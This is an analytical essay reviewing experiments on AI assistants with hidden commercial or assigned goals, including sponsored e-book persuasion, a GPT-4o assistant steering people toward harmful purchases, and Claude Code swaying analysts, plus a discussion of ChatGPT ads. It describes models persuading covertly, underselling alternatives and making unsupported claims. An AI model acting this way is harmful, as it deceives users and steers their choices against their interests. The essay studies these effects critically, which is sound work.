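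## Shopping and advice from assistants with undisclosed goals

Sellers will pay for recommendations, so a shopping assistant's maker might profit from what it recommends, unlike the maker of the search tool that overstated the cherry juice trial. The shopper would then be taking advice from a program whose instructions include a goal she doesn't know about. Two teams of researchers built assistants with hidden goals and measured how far people followed their advice. OpenAI has begun selling ads in ChatGPT and promises to keep them out of the answers.

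### Choosing an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose.

The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". No publisher had paid for this, and the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Readers who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

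In the chat versions, a reader told the assistant what she felt like reading. The assistant searched the catalogue and got back the five closest matches, one of which was sponsored. So the sponsored book was usually close to what she had asked for, and she might have enjoyed it as much as the others.

About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. In the search placement condition, readers used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books first. In chat placement, the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion condition, the researchers also told the model to persuade readers to choose sponsored books. They did the same in the labelled condition, but warned readers beforehand and put the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. In the concealed condition, they told the model to persuade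 readers without letting them notice.

| Condition | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Chance of choosing a given sponsored book, relative to any other | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without promotion | 20% | 1.0 | |
| Search placement | 22.4% | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 6.3 | 17.9% |
| Persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 5.0 | 35.1% |
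| Persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 2.7 | 9.5% |

The third column follows from the second, since there were four ordinary books for every sponsored one. The chats ran on five models, picked at random: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Salvi and his colleagues found no significant differences between them.

### Position and wording

When the descriptions were neutral, the share of readers choosing sponsored books differed by only 4.4 points between a search page and a chat, a gap that could easily be chance. The share rose by another 34 points when the model argued for those books. If 20 readers in 100 would have picked a sponsored book anyway, and nobody avoided one out of annoyance, the model persuaded 41 of the other 80 to choose one.

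In the paper's main comparison, persuasion achieved nearly three times the rate of traditional search placement. But search placement had little effect in this experiment, since its 22.4% rate was not significantly above chance. Online shops charge for top positions, presumably because buyers favour them, so placement may matter more when people are in a hurry.

Salvi and colleagues also looked at how the models argued, using three other language models to classify the descriptions in every persuasive chat. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare. Plausible-sounding claims with no support in the catalogue were much more common, and they appeared in descriptions of sponsored books 43 percentage points more often than in those of other books. The models also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book and tied it to the reader's stated tastes far more often.

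The models gave warnings and caveats 55 points more often for books without a sponsor than for sponsored ones, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book 42 points more often. Readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book in chats where the model had described the other books in these ways. Enthusiastic praise for the sponsored book didn't predict their choices, but nearly every sponsored book got it, so there was little variation to compare. These are only associations, because the models picked their tactics in response to each reader. For example, a reader who was already keen on the sponsored book might have prompted the model to say less about the others.

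If the pattern is causal, it helps explain why the persuasion was hard to spot. Shoppers who know to distrust a gushing recommendation have less reason to distrust one dull sentence about a different book, because the book itself may be dull.

### How many readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

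This score understates how many readers sensed a bias, because those who sensed one but named the wrong book also scored zero. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% of readers reported a bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which multiply to give the score of 17.9%. In the concealed condition, 14.6% reported a bias, and the score was 9.5%.

The gap is widest in the placement conditions. Of the books named by readers who reported a bias, only 24.4% were sponsored in the search condition and 37.6% in the chat condition. Dividing the scores by these figures suggests about 12% of search readers and 10% of chat readers suspected something. Many of them were probably guessing. Some people will always suspect an unfamiliar shopping site, and concealed persuasion raised the share who were suspicious by only about five points over chat placement.

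The question also missed readers who knew about the sponsorship but didn't consider it bias. In the labelled condition, every promoted book carried a label, yet the score was only 35.1%. Salvi and his colleagues suspect that readers noticed the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot argued. Others may have thought that promotion isn't biased if the seller is open about it.

Nobody asked whether the assistant had changed the reader's choice. Someone can notice that a chatbot is promoting a book and still believe she picked it for her own reasons.

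### What concealment cost the seller

Telling the models to hide their intent reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, halving the gain over chance. The models toned down the tactics that revealed their intent by personalising less, writing more about the other books and attaching fewer warnings to them. These and other measured features of the text statistically account for over 90% of the drop.

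In return, the share of readers who sensed a bias fell by about eight percentage points. Whether a seller would accept that trade depends on what customers do when they notice the bias. In the experiment, noticing had no consequences because readers couldn't shop elsewhere.

Concealment probably also reduced the number of people influenced without noticing. Take 100 readers in each condition and assume, as before, that 20 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway:

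| | Persuasion | Persuasion, concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Readers redirected | 41 | 21 |
| Readers who sensed a bias | 22 | 15 |
| Redirected without sensing a bias, at least | 19 | 6 |
| Same, if redirected readers were as likely as others to sense a bias | 32 | 18 |

The third row assumes that everyone who sensed a bias was also redirected, which is the most favourable case for the readers. The paper calls a covert agent the most concerning configuration because it is influential and nearly invisible. But on these figures, an assistant that made no effort to hide redirected more readers without their noticing, because it redirected more readers overall and most of them didn't notice.

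### Why the "Sponsored" label did so little

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the label and the warning, at 55.5% compared with 61.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a useful effect, with a rough 95% interval running from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise. The two figures also come from separate experiments, since the researchers tested unlabelled persuasion in January and labelled persuasion in February. In the experiments on writing suggestions, a warning did not protect people from a biased writing assistant.

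One reason may be that the label marks only the promoted book. If much of the persuasion came from the model's descriptions of the other four, readers would have to distrust those too, and nothing on the screen suggested they should. Suppose a reader asks for a slow, atmospheric mystery. The model writes a paragraph on why the sponsored book suits her and describes another as "a competent thriller, though some readers find the ending weak". She can discount the paragraph, but she still has no good reason to choose the thriller. The researchers had asked participants not to look books up elsewhere, whereas an ordinary shopper could read reviews.

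The models sometimes made the label work in the seller's favour as well, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Some readers may have understood the label and taken the book anyway, which isn't irrational when the book matches their request. But the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so readers unmoved by the pitch would have chosen sponsored books only a fifth of the time. The label may have helped readers who understood it notice the pitch's influence without making that influence much weaker.

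Salvi and his colleagues conclude that regulators may need to require more than disclosure. They suggest separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that has commercial goals, having independent auditors inspect the system's instructions, or restricting the techniques it may use.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

To test whether readers had followed the assistant without really wanting its book, the researchers offered each of them a choice between keeping the book and receiving a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. According to the paper, this shows the models generated "genuine conviction".

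The test was fairly sensitive. In a pilot, nearly everyone gave up the book when the bonus was $2, so most of those who turned down $1 to keep it valued it between $1 and $2. If persuasion had led readers to books worth even 30 or 40 cents less to them, noticeably more should have taken the dollar.

However, readers valued the books just after hearing the assistant's pitch, which could have raised what they thought the books were worth as well as influenced their choices. The equal keep rates could mean that the sponsored books suited readers equally well, or that they suited readers a little worse but the assistant made them sound better. Asking readers again after they had finished the book would help to distinguish these explanations.

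The pilot also shows that participants had little at stake. The books cost $7.40 on average, but participants would give one up for $2. People who care that little about which book they get have no strong reason to resist a recommendation, and they might resist more when choosing a laptop or a pension.

The researchers then told participants about the experiment, showed them which books had been sponsored, and offered the choice again. (After collecting the data, the researchers learned that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the book's price in cash.) The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition, 3.2 points in chat placement, and a non-significant 1.2 points in search placement.

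Five points is a small drop for the whole group, but only about 35 in 100 had kept the book to begin with, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Even the readers in the chat placement condition became less attached to their books, although the assistant had described every title neutrally. Some of the change was therefore probably a reaction to learning that a chatbot had hidden sponsors. (What it proves when people stand by such a choice is a question for a later section.)

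### Advice that leaves the user worse off

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a preprint by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), tested assistants that steered people towards options the researchers had designed to be bad for them.

Each of 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations. Half the situations were purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and half were emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options. For purchases, one option fitted the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one with expensive features she didn't need, and one with a low price but a continuing subscription. For emotional problems, the best option was dealing with the problem actively, and the others were avoiding it, venting and blaming oneself.

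Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, then rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral assistant had instructions to act in the user's interest. The manipulative one had a hidden target among the bad options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

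| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
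| Emotional: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the neutral assistant. The figures in the table fit the overall average in the results section better.)

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, perhaps because they expect an AI to be objective about numbers. But even with the neutral assistant, participants switched to bad choices more often for purchases than for emotional problems. The hidden goal added nearly the same amount to both, 33 points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. The purchases may have been harder to judge.

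The neutral assistant was also helping people find the best option, so part of the gap between the groups comes from good advice that the other participants never received, rather than from the harm of manipulation. A group that rated the options twice without talking to any assistant would show how much of the gap came from each.

Giving the assistant a list of manipulation tactics didn't make it more effective, and the paper concludes from this that manipulation requires no expertise. That conclusion may be too strong, because the assistant without the list was still told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, and GPT-4o had presumably learned a lot about using charm and guilt from its training text.

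Most participants found even the manipulative assistants helpful. According to the paper, this suggests that they were largely unaware of the manipulation. Among participants making purchases, 13.2% of those with the manipulative assistant and 28.9% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them. Nobody with the neutral assistant did. The true shares of suspicious participants are probably higher, since people don't write down every doubt in a comment box. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either manipulative assistant.

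The groups had about 39 people each, so these percentages are rough. Participants chose for an imaginary person, spent no money, and had to keep talking for ten turns. Someone shopping for herself might have looked up the product and found that it didn't exist, or stopped after two turns.

### Manipulation that looks like good manners

In website and app design, "dark patterns" are features that trick or pressure people into doing something they might not otherwise do, such as keeping a subscription because it is hard to cancel. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to conversation with language models. It includes unintended behaviour, because a model can learn to flatter users during training even if no one at the company asked for it.

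In one study, 34 people read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply from a chatbot. Participants readily objected when the chatbot posed as an authority, pried into private matters or seemed to have a commercial agenda. They often overlooked flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially if they were concentrating on a task, or if they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement.

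Each manipulative reply appeared beside a neutral one, which should have made the manipulation easier to notice. A user at home sees only one reply. If she asks whether to buy a €900 bicycle and the chatbot praises her taste, she can't compare that with an answer from a chatbot that didn't flatter her. A sample of 34 is too small to estimate how often people miss manipulation, but it shows that some do even with a neutral reply for comparison.

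Recognising a pattern didn't always lead participants to reject it. Most resisted when they thought the chatbot was deceiving them, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz on ordinary websites, in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. The e-book readers were more tolerant of overt persuasion, and the model sold more when it was openly enthusiastic than when it concealed its attempts to persuade.

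### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Google also runs ads in its AI Overviews and was doing so by 2024, according to a news report that Salvi and his colleagues cite.

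OpenAI's central promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company also says it labels every ad and shows it separately from the answer. It chooses ads partly based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, but says it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

OpenAI has described some of the engineering behind this promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply and another selects the ads. A language model reads the chat to nominate ads that match it. The process also includes an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT can't see the ads on a user's screen unless the user shares one with it. If a model has no information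 about which ad will appear, it can't tailor its answer to that ad.

If all this works as described, ChatGPT's ads are less like the persuasion condition than chat placement was, because in chat placement the e-book assistant included the sponsored title among its own recommendations. The experiment's most alarming figures would then come from a practice that OpenAI has promised to avoid.

Outsiders could check part of the promise. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask every account the same shopping questions. If the answers in both halves named advertisers equally often, the ads on the screen would not be changing the answers.

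Such a test couldn't detect a bias that came from training, because the same model would answer in both halves. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises this concern by asking how users could trust a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. Such a model wouldn't need to favour any particular advertiser. Ads match the topic of the conversation, so an answer that turned a question about back pain into a discussion of office chairs could earn money whichever chair company won the auction. There is no evidence here that OpenAI trains its models this way, but a separate system for selecting ads wouldn't prevent it.

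OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August and now allows some health and finance ads, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. An executive quoted in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* says that partners sometimes ask for things the company refuses to do. Anthropic, a competitor, mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials. In one, a man asks his therapist for advice about his mother, and the therapist starts promoting a dating site.

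### Agents that sell and agents that buy

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that represents the business. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of someone who sees an ad for a dining table and wants to know whether it will fit in her room. OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from the original conversation.

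Businesses can also publish such an agent for free, and users can reach it through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* quotes OpenAI's head of monetization, Benji Shomair, as saying that the free and paid versions should use the same agent. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list.

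A Sponsored Agent resembles the labelled condition in the e-book experiment, because it takes instructions from a seller and users know that someone has paid. It probably has less opportunity to use the tactics that seemed to work best there. The e-book assistant presented five books and could undersell four of them, while a furniture company's agent mostly talks about the company's own tables. Its users have also clicked on an ad, so they have about as much warning as someone who walks up to a salesperson in a shop.

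But she meets this salesperson inside the same app that gives her independent advice, and both write in fluent, friendly prose. A week later, she might remember that "ChatGPT" told her the table was good value. Researchers could test this by asking people days later where each piece of advice came from.

Advertising would be harder to recognise if the assistant did the shopping itself. In late 2026, OpenAI extended an always-on assistant called dots to every ChatGPT Plus account. It can suggest things without being asked and, in the United States, make purchases. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI doesn't use information from dots to target ads, and wants to get the unpaid experience right before it considers where ads might go. Users have to approve each purchase, but as with the hotel booking, they do so after the assistant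 has dropped the alternatives.

Leaving a decision to an AI agent doesn't necessarily protect the user from manipulation. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment using invented decisions with correct answers. The researchers tampered with the sources an assistant drew on and instructed it to reframe what it found. This lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points when people made the decisions, and by up to 28 points when AI agents decided on someone's behalf.

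Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst who spoke to Digiday, expects companies to start aiming ads at AI agents in 2027. She wants OpenAI to disclose the incentives behind any ad it shows to an agent. A "Sponsored" label on the ad wouldn't be enough, because the user might see only the product the agent picked, not the label.

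## Professional analysts working with an agent that has a preference

The shopping assistants were promoting something for a seller. An assistant can also favour one of two equally good options without anyone paying for it.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of this situation with professional data analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They ran it at Anthropic, which makes the agent the analysts used. Anthropic's post about the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure, how to interpret ambiguous evidence and what to do next.

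### The farming cooperative

The 50 participants in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) practised causal inference, a branch of statistics that tries to separate the effects of an intervention from what merely happened alongside it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8. Some members of a fictional farming cooperative had enrolled in an advisory programme. Participants had to estimate how much the advice raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend the programme to all members or discontinue it.

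The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each decision and for the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Nobody told participants that the agent had an assigned preference. Every argument they read could therefore be sound, even though the agent would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

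### Two decisions without a correct answer

One decision was how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists two options, crop yield per hectare and yield per operating cost. Suppose a farm used to grow 5 tonnes of wheat per hectare at a cost of €1,000. On the programme's advice it buys more fertiliser, and the next harvest is 5.3 tonnes per hectare at a cost of €1,060. Yield per hectare has risen by 6%, but yield per euro is still 5 kilograms. A cooperative whose members can't get more land would probably care about yield per hectare, while one whose members are short of cash might care more about yield per euro. More data wouldn't settle which measure to use, because that depends on what the cooperative wants.

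Another decision was how to compare enrolled farms with the rest. One method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's yield changed. Suppose enrolled farms went from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare while the others went from 4.5 to 4.7. The method assumes that, without any advice, enrolled farms would have gained the same 0.2 tonnes as the others, perhaps because the weather improved. The estimated effect of the programme is the remaining 0.3 tonnes, a rise of nearly 6% over the 5.2 tonnes expected without it.

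The alternative was a levels adjustment, which compares harvests after the programme and corrects for recorded differences between farms, such as their size and soil. If unenrolled farms of similar size and soil harvested 5.4 tonnes, the programme added only 0.1 tonnes, or about 2%.

Both methods rest on assumptions the analyst can't fully check. Difference-in-differences gives the wrong answer if the two groups would have changed by different amounts anyway. For example, farmers might have enrolled after an unusually poor harvest and recovered the following year with or without advice. A levels adjustment gives the wrong answer if the groups differ in something nobody recorded, such as the farmers' ambition. Competent analysts can disagree about which problem is more likely.

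Participants also had to decide how to weight the farms. Weighting them by production shows what happened to the cooperative's total harvest, while weighting them equally shows what happened to a typical member. Finally, participants had to choose whether to estimate the effect for all members or only for the farms that had enrolled. An estimate for all members is more relevant to a rollout, but the analyst has to guess how farms that never took the advice would have responded to it.

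### How often participants followed the agent

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. That agreement rate corresponds to a flip rate of 72 percentage points (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72), which is also the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the agreement rate for each decision. The flip rates below follow from these if about half the participants got each lean:

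| Decision | Options | Followed the agent | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or per operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By production, or each farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Full membership, or enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

Only about five or six people separate the top row from the bottom one, so the differences between decisions could be due to chance.

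If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin settled 72 of every 100 decisions.

The professional analysts followed their agent about as often as people followed the assistant they consulted in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment. Following the assistant was less excusable in the puzzle experiment, because people could have worked out the right answer. Neither of the analysts' options was wrong, so those who followed the agent were deferring to it rather than over-relying on it. They let its preference determine a choice they were supposed to make themselves.

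### Analysts who had already taken a side

Cornelißen reports that on 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and that many participants probably had no opinion at that point. It is less surprising for people to accept a suggestion when they have no opinion than when they would have to change their minds.

When participants had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other option, they switched 60% of the time, according to Mediafax, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. A coin flip determined whether the agent agreed, so the gap can't be explained just by people changing their minds as they learned more about the data. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 53 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The rates are rough, though, because the agent didn't speak first on only 23% of decisions,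 or about 46 of the 200 made by 50 participants.

Having an opinion seems to have protected people only slightly. If the agent agreed with half of those who had taken a side and opposed the other half, they ended up on its side about 77% of the time (the average of 94% and 60%). The figure for everyone else would then have to be about 89% to give 86% overall. Even this gap may not come from stating an opinion, because people who speak up early may be more experienced or more stubborn.

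Cornelißen compares the agent's influence to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In a meeting, for example, the first estimate tends to pull later ones towards it. Anchoring could explain part of what happened when the agent spoke first, but it doesn't explain the switches, because in those cases the participant stated a preference first.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation either. Participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of decisions. Even if they followed the agent on all of those, they must also have followed it on at least 77% of the decisions where they did take a position or ask about alternatives, because they followed it on 86% of decisions overall.

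They seldom heard the case for the other option, however. According to the researchers, whom Cornelißen quotes, the agent's influence lay in "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. (The researchers suggest that agents could argue for each option or ask for the user's view first, and the section on what keeps users thinking discusses remedies of this kind.)

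### Persuaded or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants found the agent's arguments convincing or just went along with it. TecnoAndroid assumes the participants were convinced when it argues that following a sound argument isn't giving up one's autonomy.

This is a fair objection to calling the result surrender. An analyst with an hour to finish a report might hear a good argument for yield per hectare, find nothing wrong with it and move on. A colleague's argument could have had the same effect. But there was an equally good argument for yield per operating cost, and the coin flip determined which one she heard. If she had weighed both, the coin flip should have mattered much less. The high flip rate suggests that participants mostly judged whether the agent's option was acceptable, and less often whether it was better than the alternative.

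They may also have thought the choice wasn't worth much effort. They were experienced in the statistical methods but new to farming, and the cooperative was fictional. Someone who had advised a real cooperative for years would probably know whether its members worried more about land or money. Nearly a third of participants also had two years or less of professional experience in analysis, so the word "experts" in the paper's title overstates some participants' experience.

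To test whether the agent persuades participants or they simply go along with it, researchers could give some of them an agent that states its preference without reasons. If those participants followed it nearly as often as the others did, the arguments couldn't have mattered much.

### The final recommendation

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme. Participants could also recommend prolonging the programme, and the researchers' main analysis takes this third answer into account. It puts the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the lean had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

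TecnoAndroid also reports that an analysis without adjustments for participants' characteristics gave a p-value of 0.037, and that both this value and the adjusted one come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the values, to 0.07 and 0.14, so neither would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The trial was too small to show that the effect is negligible. A one-tailed p-value of 0.069 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 40 points. If the true effect were 17 points, a trial of this size would fail to reach significance slightly more than half the time.

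TecnoAndroid plays down the 86% because of the weaker effect. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that the agent had less left to influence, because participants already had their estimates by this stage and could compare them with a set threshold, a productivity rise of 3–4%.

But the estimates depended on the earlier decisions. In the invented example, the programme's effect is nearly 6% using difference-in-differences and about 2% using a levels adjustment, and the threshold lies between them. An analyst who let the agent choose the method would also have let it choose the recommendation, even if she ignored everything it said afterwards.

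The comparison of 54% with 36% can't detect this earlier influence. A separate coin flip decided each lean, so participants whose agents favoured a rollout had about the same mix of earlier leans as those whose agents opposed it. Any effect of the earlier leans on the recommendations was therefore about equal in both groups.

Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore tested whether the four earlier leans could predict the recommendation. The leans correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to roll out or discontinue the programme, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. The published percentages imply that about 38 of the 50 participants gave one of these two answers, so the leans predicted about 31 of them correctly, and the constant guess would have predicted about 23.

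This analysis was exploratory, and a prediction rule can look more accurate than it is if researchers build and test it on the same people. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves only two or three people per outcome. Predicting the most common recommendation for each outcome would be right about three-quarters of the time even if the leans had no effect. A rule that simply added up the four leans would be less likely to fit chance patterns.

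The link is plausible even without the 82% figure, because the leans strongly affected the analytical choices, the estimate depended on those choices, and participants had a threshold for turning the estimate into a recommendation. Repeating the trial with new analysts could show how strong the link is.

The researchers also looked at whether the agent could lead participants to make recommendations that conflicted with their own estimates. For example, an analyst might estimate that the advice raised yields by 6% and still recommend discontinuing it. The agent's preference increased such recommendations by 23 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

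### What the analysts noticed

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the traveller who never learned that her agent had set a price limit. For example, a participant who had measured productivity by yield per hectare knew that she had done so. She was less likely to know how much that choice had depended on her agent, and no participant guessed that the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences.

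In a survey, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been right, since the agent's lean on the recommendation had an uncertain effect and many participants may have compared the estimate with the threshold themselves. But Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these participants about as much as those who gave it the leading role. Participants who had followed its lean on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

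The researchers then asked participants to justify their choices. In at least one answer, 77% repeated one of their agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15%, or seven or eight people, mentioned the agent in any answer. According to the paper's abstract, the 15% includes anyone who mentioned the agent at all, so the share who credited it with an argument could be lower. Mediafax and TecnoAndroid instead describe the 15% as people who said that their arguments came from the AI.

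The other 85% may have known where their reasons came from. An analyst explaining why she chose difference-in-differences will normally describe the method's advantages, not who suggested it, and she might also leave out a suggestion from a colleague. TecnoAndroid notes that it is unclear whether participants knew they were presenting the agent's reasons as their own.

Some of the repeated arguments may not have come from the agent. There are only a few standard arguments for difference-in-differences, and many of these analysts must have known them before the trial. One check would be to compare participants whose agent had recommended the method with those who chose it even though their agent had argued for a levels adjustment. If both groups gave the same reasons, the overlap wouldn't show much borrowing. There were only a handful of such cases in the trial, though, because so few participants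 went against their agent. However, the nearly identical wording is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Professionals may find it especially easy to explain a choice without mentioning what influenced it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. The altered prices influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience as strongly as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

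Turner concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. He worries more that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered.

A more direct question might have revealed more about what participants noticed. Researchers could show each participant her four choices and ask how likely she would have been to make each one if the agent had argued for the other option. If participants understood the agent's influence, their answers would imply that about 72% of the choices would have changed. The gap between that figure and a lower estimate, such as 20%, would measure how much influence went unnoticed.

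### Agents without an assigned lean

The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary coding agent might describe both options, mention one in passing, or write the code for one without comment. Describing both would probably lower the flip rate, while writing the code without comment could raise it, because the user might never learn there was a choice.

Ordinary agents do have preferences. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the five choices were independent, the agent must have picked its usual option about 98% of the time on each (0.98 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.90). Two analysts who left these decisions to it would nearly always end up with the same analysis. (The section on when unnoticed influence takes a decision away from the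 user considers what happens when many teams share one model's preferences.)

Agents' choices may vary more on other tasks or with other settings. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave agents running on four models full control over data cleaning, variables and statistical methods. It also kept the models' output random enough to add variety to their analyses.

An agent's preference can also depend on what the user tells it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that giving agents opposing beliefs often led them to report opposing conclusions from the same data, even though nobody had asked them for a particular result. After trying several analyses, the agents tended to report one that fitted their assigned belief.

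The wording of a question can have a similar effect. The agents in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* were most likely to answer yes when a question's framing matched the model's existing beliefs, and least likely when it went against them.

An analyst who mentions early on that she expects the advice to work might therefore get an agent that favours the same view. She would rarely disagree with it, and its support could make her more confident in a view it had partly picked up from her. The trial can't show how often this happens, because a coin flip decided what the agent favoured, regardless of what the participant said.

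### One task, a late registration and the company's own product

All four decisions belonged to one analysis of synthetic data, so the trial covers about 200 decisions but only one problem. Analysts might defer less on questions they know well. Economists who have spent years arguing about how to measure poverty, for example, probably wouldn't let an agent choose the measure for them.

The researchers registered their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, only after 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its results, and here some results might already have been available. This hardly matters for the main finding, because even if all 17 had followed the agent on every decision, the other 33 would still have followed it about 79% of the time, a flip rate of about 58 points. The timing could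 matter more for the final recommendation, where one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05 and another above it, but the researchers treated the less favourable value as their main result.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It earns money from Claude Code, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much the agent sways experts without their realising it. But it also has some reason to publish striking warnings, because it has a reputation for safety research to maintain. A replication by outsiders using other companies' agents would reduce the influence of both incentives and show whether the result is specific to Claude.

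### The analysts who worked without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without an agent. Mediafax reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 minutes for those with one. Six of the 11 (55%) made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6%), a difference too large to attribute to chance.

It doesn't follow that the agent prevented the errors. The 11 had chosen to work without it, and on average they had less experience than the others, so they would probably have taken longer and made more mistakes anyway. To measure the benefit, the researchers would have had to assign agents at random.

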